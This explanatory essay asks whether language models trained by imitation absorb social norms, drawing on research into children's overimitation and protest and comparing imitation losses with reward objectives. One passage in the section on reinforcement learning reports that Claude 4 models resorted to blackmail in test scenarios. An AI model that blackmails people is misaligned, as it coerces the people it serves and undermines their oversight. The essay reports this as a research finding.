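# Do imitation-trained models absorb norms along with competence?

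## What would it mean for a model to absorb a norm?

Overimitation is copying steps in a demonstration that visibly contribute nothing to its goal. Young children who watch an adult open a puzzle box often repeat the useless steps along with the ones that open it, and they correct people who leave the useless steps out.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, also learn mostly by imitation, from far more text than any child will ever encounter. Do models trained this way absorb the norms of the people who wrote the text, as well as their skill? And do those norms survive when developers go on to train the same models on reward? The answers depend on how developers build a model, so that comes first.

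### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. Training changes the weights little by little to improve a score, and different stages of training use scores that measure different things.

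Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights and x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the text. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the writer in fact wrote. Developers call the result a base model. It has most of the knowledge the finished product will have, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests.

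The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of fully open models. The largest trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on about 1.9 trillion additional, carefully chosen tokens with the same objective. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, or generated by software. It is therefore a simplification to say that some current models imitate human text, because they also imitate machine output, and any human norms in that output reach them indirectly.

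Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, continues training on a much smaller set of demonstrations that pair requests with the kind of answer the developers want. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage applies the same likelihood loss to new examples, and it elicits and formats abilities more than it adds them. It is still imitation, as is distillation, where a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

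Preference training changes the score. A judge rates the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers that rate higher. The judge is either a person or a smaller model that predicts people's verdicts. The two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and a cheaper relative, direct preference optimization (DPO). Task-reward training puts an automatic check in the judge's place: the proof is valid or it isn't, the program passes its tests or it doesn't. In reinforcement learning of either kind the aim is to maximise

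$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

the average reward R over texts x that the model itself writes. Nobody's recorded behaviour appears in that formula.

So pretraining and instruction tuning use imitation, while preference training and task-reward training use reward. Real pipelines mix the two more freely than the list suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, notes that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training altogether. The K2 Team trained five separate specialists by task reward, merged their weights into one model, and finished with imitation, in another round of training on demonstrations. Several stages of both kinds of training usually separate a base model from the released product.

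A common view is that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours a model has already learned by imitation. *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source", because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one the model never makes. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* extends this to norms, arguing that post-training (everything after pretraining) works because it selects from a "normative prior" that pretraining has already produced. Some evidence from the AI company Anthropic fits this view. Its researchers investigated why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. They considered whether the company's own rewards had encouraged it, and concluded that the larger cause was gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what pretraining had supplied. This is one company's diagnosis of one behaviour. The behaviour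 was also a bad one, and human text records people breaking norms as well as keeping them. Reinforcement learning can also remove behaviours, so this view doesn't settle whether norms absorbed in pretraining survive it.

### Norms, conventions and mere regularities

Psychologists disagree about what goes on in the mind of someone who follows a norm, which makes most of their definitions awkward to apply to a machine. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (Westra and Andrews, 2022) avoids this problem by defining a "normative regularity" as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained when individuals stick to it because of how others react when someone follows it or departs from it.

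Their counterexample is a group of savannah animals that all drink at the same watering hole in the dry season. Even if every animal does this, it is not a norm, because the scarcity of water explains it and an animal that drank elsewhere would provoke no response. People who open doors with their right hands aren't following a norm either. By contrast, someone who jumps a queue or talks loudly on the phone at a funeral can expect disapproval.

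The reaction need not be harsh or even deliberate. Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity* (2024), count praise, inclusion and teaching as maintenance, and also puzzled bystanders avoiding an individual who behaves differently. They exclude conformity that arises only because individuals copy those around them. This makes it difficult to say that a pretrained model absorbs norms, because it comes to conform by copying. By their standard, a model alone in a chat window has no norms, however faithfully it reproduces ours.

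Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, call this situation "emulated regularity". People maintained the norm in the communities whose text the model learned from, but nobody has ever maintained it among the models. They contrast this with a child who learns a rule by imitation after everyone has stopped enforcing it. The child belongs to the community that once enforced the rule and could do so again.

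Preference training could be seen as enforcement, since people reward the answers they approve of. Anagnou and Salge grant that it is a kind of social maintenance, but point out that the developer supplies the reward and that the reward is gone once the model is in use. Their answer seems right for a deployed model, but it also implies that something close to human approval and disapproval does act on the weights during preference training, unlike in training against an automatic check.

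Absorbing a norm, then, requires less than having one. A model absorbs a norm if it learns a behaviour from the records of a community whose reactions maintained that behaviour, and keeps producing it where those reactions are absent.

A convention is a norm whose content is arbitrary, in that another rule would have served as well. Which side of the road to drive on is the textbook case. Anagnou and Salge cite a less obvious one, a survey of sharecropping in over 300 Indian villages. When a harvest may fail, a landowner and a labourer who each take a share of it also share the loss, and that is one reason so many of them agree to such terms. It does not explain the size of the shares. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones. (Anagnou and Salge make arbitrariness of this sort one of their three tests for any norm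 among AI agents, a stricter usage than Westra and Andrews's.)

Conventions are especially useful for testing models because their content can't be worked out from the task. A capable agent might work out for itself that code should be tested before it is shared, but an agent that gets the local crop share right must have learned it from people or their records. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silly rules" for arbitrary norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, that have no bearing on anyone's material welfare but that communities enforce vigorously.

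Suppose a software team has a silly rule that every file must open with a comment header giving the author, the date and a line on the file's purpose. The computer skips comments, so a program runs and passes its tests identically with or without the header, but the team's code reviewer sends back files that lack one. Writing the header belongs to the normative layer of what a programmer on that team learns, which is the part of learned behaviour that people expect or endorse but that does not increase success at the task.

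Where this layer begins depends on what counts as the task. If the team installs an automatic check that rejects files without headers, including the header becomes part of passing, and task reward could teach it. Not every behaviour that is useless for the task is a norm, either. Perhaps one programmer on the team also ends every comment with two full stops, and nobody would notice if the habit stopped. This is an idiosyncrasy, and a newcomer who copied it along with the header would have mistaken it for a team norm.

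### Knowing, following and enforcing

Westra and Andrews divide the psychology of norms into three questions: how individuals learn the norms around them, why they conform, and how the behaviour of others sustains the norms. A model can absorb a norm to three degrees, which roughly match these questions, and each degree needs its own evidence.

**Knowing.** The model can state the rule. If asked what this team expects at the top of a file, it describes the header. This grade is easy to test with a set of questions that have known answers. Passing is weak evidence of anything further, because models train on style guides and arguments about them, and can learn to describe a practice without adopting it. Base models answer questions unreliably, so an experimenter can instead compare the probability the model assigns to a correct description of the rule with the probability it assigns to a false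 one.

A model **follows** the norm when it writes the header unasked. To show this, an experimenter has to give it an ordinary programming task without mentioning headers and count how often it writes one. The experimenter also needs a comparison case, such as a team known to work without headers, because a model that puts one on every file everywhere has picked up a formatting habit and may have missed whose rule it is. What the model says about its own conduct does not count as evidence. Anagnou and Salge warn that AI agents may apologise for a breach and promise to change without changing what they do, so they want researchers to measure norms in actions.

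**Enforcing.** The model objects when others break the rule. To test this, we can ask it to review a colleague's file that is correct and passes every test but has no header, and see whether it asks for the header or withholds approval until the header is added. The request should be a plain one for a review. "List any rules this file breaks" invites the objection, so a good answer would show only that the model knows the rule and can spot a breach. People commonly enforce norms without being asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that individuals often become motivated to enforce the norms they adopt as well as comply with them, through responses ranging from correction and visible disapproval to gossip, ostracism and violence. Any such response is a sanction if it leaves the violator worse off. A remark that the colleague can ignore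 is a mild sanction, and refusing to let the file into the shared code is a stronger one.

People who enforce a rule don't always follow it, and people who follow it don't always know it. Westra and Andrews describe young children who detect and correct violations of a norm they may not be able to put into words, and some code reviewers demand headers but forget their own. There is even less reason to expect the grades to occur together in a language model, which could learn to state a rule from style guides, to follow it from finished code, and to complain about violations from review threads. A claim that a model "has learned social norms" is hard to assess without knowing which of these was measured.

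### Norms in the weights and norms in the prompt

A model can also acquire a rule in two ways. Training can store the rule in the weights, so that it is present at the start of every conversation. Or the model can pick it up from the prompt, the text it is currently processing, and lose it when that text is gone. Researchers call this second way in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights.

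If a model sees ten of the team's files, all with headers, and includes a header when asked for an eleventh, it has continued a pattern in its prompt. That result doesn't show whether training taught it anything about headers. If the model includes a header when asked for a file in an empty project, with no examples, the header can only come from its weights.

The two routes differ in how they generalise as well as in how long the result lasts. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) summarises a series of studies in which learning from the prompt typically generalised more flexibly than learning in the weights. The mechanisms also looked different, one closer to applying a rule and the other closer to matching stored examples, and they may rest on separate circuits that compete during training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context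 learning and finetuning* (2025), a controlled comparison, suggests what learning in the weights can miss. Training texts may imply a fact without stating it, as "A is B's teacher" implies that B is A's pupil. The model can use such facts more easily if developers have it infer them in the prompt and then train it on the results.

Training a model on a text also has different side effects from putting the text in its prompt. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) used 1,320 short texts with outlandish content to study "priming", the tendency of a keyword from such a text to turn up afterwards in other contexts. When a model was trained on the texts, the keyword's probability beforehand was related to how much priming followed. This relationship was much weaker when the texts were in the prompt. A rule learned through training may therefore spread into contexts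 where nobody wanted it, in a way that the same rule in a prompt does not.

Learning from the prompt also involves more than one skill. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes copying a nearby example from combining information across the whole prompt, and finds that the components of in-context learning can develop along different paths during training. A model that copies a header from the file just above may not have inferred the team's rule from the whole set of files.

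Experiments on norms tend to test one side of this distinction, and their results are easily mistaken for evidence about the other. *Reading the Room*, for example, tests what a model can learn from its prompt. Wynn and colleagues studied normative competence, the ability to infer from behaviour and sanctions which rules a community enforces and to act on them. They used rules that a model was unlikely to have seen in pretraining, such as replacing the word "because" with the invented word "brimble", so a model that succeeds must be relying on what it observes during the experiment. Failure would show that the model is poor at working out new norms on the spot, not that pretraining had left it without norms.

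Some prompts fall in between. Anagnou and Salge give the example of telling a model "you are in a Japanese listening bar". This names a setting but gives no rule and no example of anyone keeping quiet. If the model's replies turn hushed, it is applying a norm from training to the setting in the prompt.

Given this distinction, reward training could affect norms in two ways. Because it changes the model's weights, it could directly weaken a norm stored in them, such as the header. It could also leave stored norms intact but change how readily the model picks up a new team's rules from the files it sees. Fewer headers in an empty project would be evidence of the first effect, and fewer headers after ten examples would suggest the second.

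## Why do children copy useless steps and enforce them?

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, psychologists at the University of St Andrews, wanted to know when chimpanzees copy another individual's actions and when they pursue the same result in their own way, a strategy called emulation. They tested children as a comparison, and the children behaved more oddly than the chimpanzees.

### Children, chimpanzees and bonobos

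*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes two boxes of the same design, one opaque and one transparent. Each had a hole in the top behind a bolt, and a hole in the front behind a door. The reward lay in a tube that opened only to the front. A human demonstrator removed the bolt, pushed a stick through the top hole and hit a barrier inside, which accomplished nothing. The demonstrator then opened the door and used the same stick to pull the reward out through the front hole. Only the transparent box let an observer see that the top hole didn't lead to the reward.

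Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen children aged three and four from Scottish nurseries took part. Each saw three demonstrations before a first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts, then repeated this with the other box. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

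| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 0% | 8% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 75% | 80% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step of poking a stick into the top hole, but largely stopped once they could see that it was useless. Those that started with the transparent box mostly ignored the step, and kept ignoring it when they could no longer see inside. The children copied the step whether or not they could see inside.

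The children don't seem to have copied the useless steps just to please the experimenter. In a pilot study, children had told her they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main study she told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker. She then left the room, and an inconspicuous camera filmed the child. The children still copied her, and typically put the bolt and the door back before calling her in.

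Only six chimpanzees or eight children saw the boxes in each order. Captive chimpanzees also already know how to use sticks, so one that pokes a stick into the top hole may have learned where to poke without copying the action. Clay and Tennie raised this objection in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* and used hand gestures instead of a stick. Before opening a small wooden box, their demonstrator either rubbed it with the back of the hand and twisted a wrist in the air, or traced a cross on the lid and then followed the groove around the edge. Of 53 children aged three to five who saw such gestures, 42 copied at least one, and about a third of those copied both. None of the 19 children who saw the box opened without gestures made any. The 46 bonobos all saw the gestures, and none copied them.

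Clay told Science News, in *When kids imitate others, they're just being human*, that ignoring the gestures "is the rational thing to do". That may be slightly unfair to the children. Their box was a replica that didn't open, so a child who had failed with the obvious method had some reason to try everything else the adult had done. The bonobos had the same reason but still went straight to prising at the box. In both experiments the apes watched a human rather than one of their own species, which could have discouraged copying, but the chimpanzees readily copied a human when the box was opaque.

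### Four explanations

Lyons, Young and Keil, who introduced the word "overimitation" in 2007, think children come to believe that the useless step matters. On their account, a child who watches an adult act deliberately automatically encodes each action as a cause of the outcome. Their best evidence is that children kept copying at high rates despite several attempts to stop them. *Why do children overimitate?* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013) describes these attempts. Lyons and colleagues first trained children to tell "silly" actions from useful ones, then told them not to do anything silly. They also put the children under time pressure and made the task a competition, so that every wasted movement risked losing the game. A child who only wanted to please would presumably have obeyed the instruction not to be silly.

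Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, found other signs of mistaken causal reasoning. They asked 131 French and German children aged nine and ten to fish a small bucket out of a bottle with a pipe cleaner and a piece of string. After a minute's attempt, each child watched a video in which an adult did something useless and then bent the pipe cleaner into a hook. Some children saw the adult make a useless loop in the same pipe cleaner, while others saw the adult lay the string in a circle around the bottle. More children copied the useless action when it involved the same tool as the useful one, and more copied it if they had failed at the task beforehand. Whether the adult smiled made no difference. Confusion about causes would explain this pattern well, and a wish to bond with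 the adult would not. (The two useless actions differed in more than the number of tools, however. A loop on the end of a pipe cleaner might look like a handle, and string around a bottle doesn't look like anything.)

But confusion can't fully explain the copying, because children also copy steps that they call silly. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used objects that were easy to understand. In one task an adult unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice with a finger, and took the lid off to get a toy duck. The researchers asked 94 children aged five to eight to get the duck out as quickly as they could, and many tapped the lid. The children later rated clips of each action from sensible to silly, and they had copied actions they rated as silly. Some may have changed their minds before giving these ratings, since they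 had handled all the objects by then, but they probably never thought that tapping helped to open the box.

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson argued in 2011 that children see the extra step as part of the right way to do the task, a norm whose reason they may not know. In an experiment that Marsh and colleagues summarise, five-year-olds had to say before acting whether they would do the unnecessary step, and why. Only 10% of those who did it gave a causal reason, and the other 90% could not justify it at all. We would expect this if the children were following a rule because it is the rule, but also if they simply didn't know why they did it, so how children treat other people is better evidence of norm learning.

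According to affiliation accounts, children copy in order to be like the demonstrator, or to be liked. An experiment in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) supports this idea. Children aged four and five saw one adult open a puzzle box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. They were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had shown it was in the room, but tended towards the efficient one when left alone, so they had understood that the extra steps were optional. Marsh and colleagues also found that their older children copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video. However, the older children copied less when the demonstrator looked at them, even though eye contact should strengthen any wish to bond.

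Andrew Whiten and others have proposed a simpler explanation, that copying everything and refining later is a good policy. Most of what people do on purpose has a point, even when an onlooker can't see it, and a learner can drop the pointless parts with experience. A child following this policy needs neither a false belief about causes nor any interest in the demonstrator, and should therefore copy strangers too.

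### Copying strangers and copying villains

Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, tested that last point at Edinburgh Zoo. They put a transparent puzzle box among the games in a science area for visitors. When someone approached, a researcher posing as another visitor removed a useless bolt, poked a probe into a useless hole, and then took out the reward, which was a note of congratulation. She then put everything back and left. Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 repeated all or part of the useless sequence. Only 18 of 121 people who had seen no demonstration did any of it. Young children, older children and adults did not differ significantly, and none of the participants knew they were in an experiment.

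The comparison group may have contained more impatient visitors, because it included some who started on the box before the researcher could begin her demonstration, but the gap between the groups is too wide for this to explain. The visitors had no teacher to satisfy and nobody to befriend, which counts against affiliation as a general explanation. The result counts less against norm learning, since there is plausibly a proper way to use a zoo exhibit.

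Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, went further and gave some children a demonstrator they had good reason to dislike. Five-year-olds sat colouring pictures with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture and threw it in the bin, and the third comforted the victim with a fresh sheet. Then either the adult who had torn the picture or the one who had helped showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box. The demonstration included useless steps: clapping, pushing a lever back and forth, tapping a rod on the palm and pressing a dead button. The only step that worked, putting the rod in, came after these. Both adults left the room while the child had a turn.

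The children copied the villain as much as the helper. When the other adult then showed them the efficient way, both groups copied the useless steps less. Only the children who had seen the helper demonstrate those steps still performed them more than children who had seen no demonstration.

Schleihauf and Hoehl take this to show two processes. At first, children copy quickly and with little thought, particularly when an action looks like one that usually does something, such as pressing a button. Once they know of an alternative, they weigh it up, and their feelings about the people involved begin to affect their choice. Affiliation alone would not lead a child to copy the villain, and confusion about causes would not make a child stick with the helper's useless steps more than the villain's. We can't tell from this design whether children in the second phase were sticking with the helper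 or distancing themselves from the villain, because the two always swapped roles. Still, an initial habit of copying followed by more selective judgement fits more of the evidence than any one of the four explanations alone.

Keupp and colleagues point out in their 2013 paper that copying alone can't show why someone copies, which matters for any attempt to repeat this work with machines. A child will tap the lid whether they think the step is necessary, want to be like the adult, or think this is how it's done.

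### Protest

Children's reactions when somebody else leaves the step out are more revealing. The method comes from *The Sources of Normativity*, in which Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds made-up games with made-up names. In one, "daxing" meant pushing a block across a board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as an accident. Then a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult had shown both actions as equally acceptable and named neither. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tilted the board in the same way.

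Three-year-olds used openly normative words, such as "No! It does not go like this!", more often when Max made a mistake. Two-year-olds showed this difference only when the researchers also counted plain commands like "Take the stick!".

In a follow-up experiment, all the children, again three-year-olds, learned the same game. A half-red, half-blue block served as a die and decided whether a player could put a block through a hole in a wall. Max then said either that he would dax too or that he wasn't going to dax and would rather build. Either way, he ignored the game and built with the blocks. The children protested far more when he had said he would dax, so they were objecting to building by someone who claimed to be playing, not to building itself. Two-year-olds did much the same with a simpler game, though they almost always protested by giving commands. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) conclude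 from a review of such experiments that children treat the rules of a game as binding on anyone who plays it, including themselves.

*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) argues that a child's protest has more than one possible explanation. The control conditions rule out simple dislike of what Max did, but not the possibility that children objected because he said one thing and did another. In the follow-up, Max's announcement matched his action in the control version and contradicted it in the other. The children also had some encouragement to protest, because Max made practical blunders in warm-up tasks to get them used to correcting him. Those who intervened more in the warm-up also protested more later.

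Games like these have no practical purpose, so the children were not overimitating when they followed the rules. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy brought the two lines of work together in 2013. They gave 95 children, aged three and five, tasks that had a real effect but included a useless step. In one task, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which did nothing, and then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. The researchers varied how she introduced this sequence. In the "method" condition, she first showed how the bell could ring, then said she would do something else, "daxing", and performed the whole sequence. In the "goal" condition, she only said she was going to ring the bells, and then performed the same sequence.

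After the child's first turn, a puppet played twice, once with the useless step and once without. The bell rang both times. The child then had another turn.

Every child copied the useless step in at least one of the three tasks. When the puppet left it out, children protested clearly in 29% of cases, and about half of the children protested at least once. They hardly ever objected when the puppet included it. Of the protests, 84% used normative language. A child who believed that the clock hand made the bell ring might well have objected while the puppet was playing, but would have had no reason to keep objecting after the bell rang without it. Keupp and colleagues therefore counted protests made after the bell rang separately, and found the same pattern. A child who only wanted to be like the adult also seems to have little reason to mind what the puppet did.

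Children copied the useless step at similar, high rates in both conditions, and the researchers detected no effect of the framing on copying. But children in the method condition protested more when someone else left the step out, a difference that a study measuring only copying would have missed. Keupp and colleagues suggest that children in the goal condition may have seen the extra step as one person's quirk, worth copying but not obligatory, much as someone might copy a footballer's goal celebration. If so, these children were distinguishing a norm from a quirk, as shown by what they demanded of others.

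(The objection about broken announcements applies here too. A puppet that says it will ring the bells and rings them has kept its word, while one that says it will dax and skips a step has not. But some children protested in the goal condition as well, and there the puppet had done everything it promised.)

The researchers also asked the children whether the puppet had played correctly. In both conditions, five-year-olds called the omission wrong and the full sequence right more often than chance. Three-year-olds did not do so in either condition, although they too had protested. They may have struggled with the questions. The three grades of absorbing a norm did not vary together in this experiment, which measured following by the children's own copying, enforcing by their protest, and something close to knowing by their answers.

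### When children stop copying

Children are still selective about which useless steps they copy. Horner and Whiten cite an earlier experiment in which three-year-olds left out an irrelevant action after the demonstrator had said "Oops". Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, found that preschoolers copy useless actions selectively when performing them uses up materials. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, used the bottle and string with French and Serbian children who had failed to get the bucket out unaided. Only a third copied the useless circle of string. By their count, about 60% of overimitation studies had used Horner and Whiten's box, with its single stick for both holes, so the high rates of copying in much of the literature may be partly due to that one piece of equipment.

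Nearly all of these experiments also differ from everyday life in that everyone the child watches does the same thing. Evans, Laland and colleagues, in *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly ‘optimal-’*, showed 4- to 6-year-olds a video of four women taking a capsule out of a transparent box. All four used the same effective method, but the researchers varied how many of them first slid a door open and shut twice for no reason.

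| Demonstrators who did the useless step | Children who did it on their first try | Children who did it on all three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Four of four | 86% | 70% |
| Three of four | 41% | 21% |
| One of four | 14% | not significantly different from three of four |
| No video | 16% | 0% |

One dissenter halved the copying. When the women instead used two different methods that worked equally well, 76% of children followed the majority on the first try, so the drop was not because children ignore majorities. The dissenter seems to have shown them they could do without the step. But beliefs about what was necessary can't fully explain the results. Children in both mixed groups saw someone succeed without the useless step, yet they copied it much more when three women did it than when one did.

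Evans and colleagues argue that without teaching, punishment or some other reinforcement, a useless step that most people perform will rapidly give way to a more efficient method. Their evidence is that most children who saw a majority do the step copied the one woman who left it out. Even children who saw all four women do the useless step held on to the useful action better: 92% used the demonstrated method on all three tries, against 70% for the useless step. If the argument is right, such steps survive because of protest, and copying alone would not sustain them.

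Experiments appear to conflict on whether children stop copying useless steps when they lose something by it. Children studied by Lyons and colleagues kept copying when it wasted time and could lose them a game, while Keupp's preschoolers became selective when it wasted materials. The dual-process account offers one possible explanation. Schleihauf and Hoehl list time pressure among the conditions that trigger quick, unreflective copying, so a race may be the wrong way to find out whether children care about such losses. A visible loss of materials might instead give them a reason to stop and think. This is a guess, since the two sets of experiments differed in other ways too, and testing it would require varying both kinds of loss in one task.

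Other disagreements are harder to reconcile. Several studies found that children rarely copy a useless action that doesn't touch the box containing the reward, and Frick and colleagues count this as evidence for causal confusion. But in Keupp's 2013 games, the useless steps were all on a separate object, and every child copied at least one. The findings on age are also puzzling. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that infants choose efficient means over inefficient ones, while older children, who understand more about causes, do not. In most samples studied, overimitation appears between 18 months and three years and then increases with age, including among Kalahari Bushman children aged two to thirteen. But Frick, Clément and Gruber cite a study of children without formal schooling who began to overimitate only at about seven. If practice at being taught affects when overimitation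 appears, some of the habit may be learned.

Recent work has not found a simple social cue that triggers this copying either. Rizvanović and colleagues expected children to copy a useless step more after seeing two people coordinate on it, because coordination would make the step look more like a convention. They tested 101 children aged three to six in Vienna and Budapest, with a box that one person or two could operate. Neither the number of adults who showed the step nor their coordination made a clear difference to how often children copied it. The box was opaque, which weakens the evidence, because even chimpanzees copy useless steps when they can't see inside. The study also measured only copying, and Keupp's 2013 experiment suggests that coordination could have changed how children understood the step in a way that affected only whether they protested.

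### What a model would have to do to match a child

In these experiments, a child sees a step a few times and acts minutes later. For a language model, this is closer to reading demonstrations in a prompt than to pretraining. The child's existing readiness to treat such steps as the way things are done corresponds better to what a model has learned in training. A fair comparison would therefore give the model a few demonstrations of a new practice in its prompt and test how it interprets them.

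To match what children do, a model would first have to copy useless steps faithfully. After seeing several files with a useless header, it should write the header more often than it does without the examples. There should also be independent evidence that it can tell the header has no effect on the program. A model that can't tell is like the chimpanzee with the opaque box, which copied useless steps because it couldn't tell which steps mattered.

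It would also need to copy selectively, since a system that reproduces whatever it is shown would also copy faithfully. The children copied less when a demonstrator dissented, when an action was marked as an accident, and when copying used up materials. A model that matched them would write the header less often if one of four programmers left it out and the code was still accepted, or if a programmer apologized for pasting it in by mistake.

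The inference that a step is a rule is harder to observe. The children in Keupp's two conditions copied equally, so equal copying by a model would not show whether the model had taken the header for a team rule or for one programmer's habit. An experimenter would have to change the cues, for instance by naming the practice or attributing it to one person, and then test whether the model expects the header from a programmer it has not seen.

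Finally, the model should protest when another programmer omits the header, even after the program has passed its tests, but not if that programmer is working on a project with different rules. Children protested in fewer than a third of the cases where they could have, after a warm-up that encouraged them to speak up. A model that objected every time would therefore not match the children, and one that usually stayed silent might be closer to them than it seemed.

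## What does imitation teach that reward does not?

In one of the child experiments, an adult tapped the lid of a box before taking it off, and many children did the same. In a hypothetical community, people tap first 90% of the time, and two machine learners are new to the box. The first trains to predict what people in the community do, while the second gets a reward whenever it opens the box. Both may become equally good at opening it, but only the first learner's training favours tapping.

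### The tap under each objective

The pretraining loss adds up −log p over the tokens of a text. Averaged over many cases of one yes-or-no step, it becomes the cross-entropy

$$L(p) = -f \ln p - (1-f)\ln(1-p)$$

where f is the share of cases in which people tap and p is the probability that the learner gives to a tap. Now take a learner that taps with probability p and opens the box with probability q whether it has tapped or not. Its average reward is

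$$J(p) = pq + (1-p)q = q$$

and p drops out. The table gives both quantities for f = 0.9 and q = 0.95. The loss is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

| Learner's probability of tapping | Imitation loss per case | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.15 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.47 | 0.95 |

A learner that matches the community has a loss of about 0.33 nats per case, which is the lowest possible because people's own behaviour varies. Leaving the tap out raises the loss a lot, and tapping almost every time raises it a little.

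The imitation loss has no term for whether the box opened. If lifting a catch opened the box, and people did it in 90% of cases, a learner that gave it a probability of 1% would have the same average loss of 4.15 nats.

The reward column has the same value in every row, so reward neither encourages nor discourages tapping. A learner trained on reward alone keeps whatever tapping habit it started with, apart from some random drift. If the developer also penalizes time or length, training discourages tapping. Developers usually train language models on reward after imitation, so the models may already have the habit, and how fast reward training would remove it is a separate question.

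### What matching frequencies leaves out

The 0.33 nats measure prediction, and a learner can predict the tap without representing it as something people must do. Nine people in ten might always tap while the tenth never does, everyone might tap nine times out of ten, or most of the recordings might show one person with a nervous habit. If the learner can't tell who is acting, the loss on the tap is the same in all three cases.

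The rest of the record can show whether tapping is a rule. If it is, someone may complain when a person skips it, and a learner that also predicts what people say next can lower its loss by predicting the complaint. So text can teach that a step is obligatory, but through different tokens from those that teach the step itself. A corpus with plenty of finished work but few arguments about it would teach the practice and give little evidence that it is required.

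Children don't seem to match frequencies in this way, at least over a few demonstrations. When three of the four women in Evans and colleagues' video did the useless step, fewer than half of the children copied it on their first try, whereas a frequency matcher would have copied it 75% of the time. Copying more faithfully than the children did would not make a model more like them.

Real text also mixes many communities. Suppose half the recordings come from a town where people tap in 90% of cases and half from a town where they tap in 10%. A learner that ignores the difference can do no better than p = 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.69 nats per case. If something in the recordings reveals the town, a learner that uses it can reduce the loss to 0.33 again. Training therefore favours the use of any cue that identifies a community, such as dialect, file type or the name of a forum. The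 model learns many conventions, and whether it taps depends on the cues in the prompt. Without cues, it may produce a blend that no actual community practises.

### Learning the wrong cue

A cue can reliably accompany a behaviour in the records without having anything to do with why people behave that way. Researchers in robotics and self-driving cars have long known about this problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. The same network drives well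 when the dashboard is masked.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues let the network see the demonstrator's previous action in five simple control tasks and video games. In every task, its predictions on unseen demonstrations remained nearly perfect, and in Pong they were better than without the extra information, but it performed the tasks worse. The paper also reproduces results from another team's driving simulator, where a network that could see the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that couldn't, but had about twice as many collisions.

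Demonstrations alone could not show which inputs mattered. The remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, test different subsets, and keep the one that earned the most reward. In the two simplest tasks, this took only tens of attempts. Asking the demonstrator what to do in selected situations also worked in those two tasks, but not in the video games.

Mistakes about conventions are harder to repair through trial and error. Suppose a model has seen comment headers mostly in one team's files, all of them in Python, and has learned to associate the header with Python when it is actually the team's convention. Running the code against a test suite would never reveal the mistake, because the program passes with or without the header, but asking the team would. De Haan and colleagues suspect that questions failed in the video games because agreeing with an expert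 is an imperfect proxy for scoring points. With a convention, however, agreeing with the community is the whole aim.

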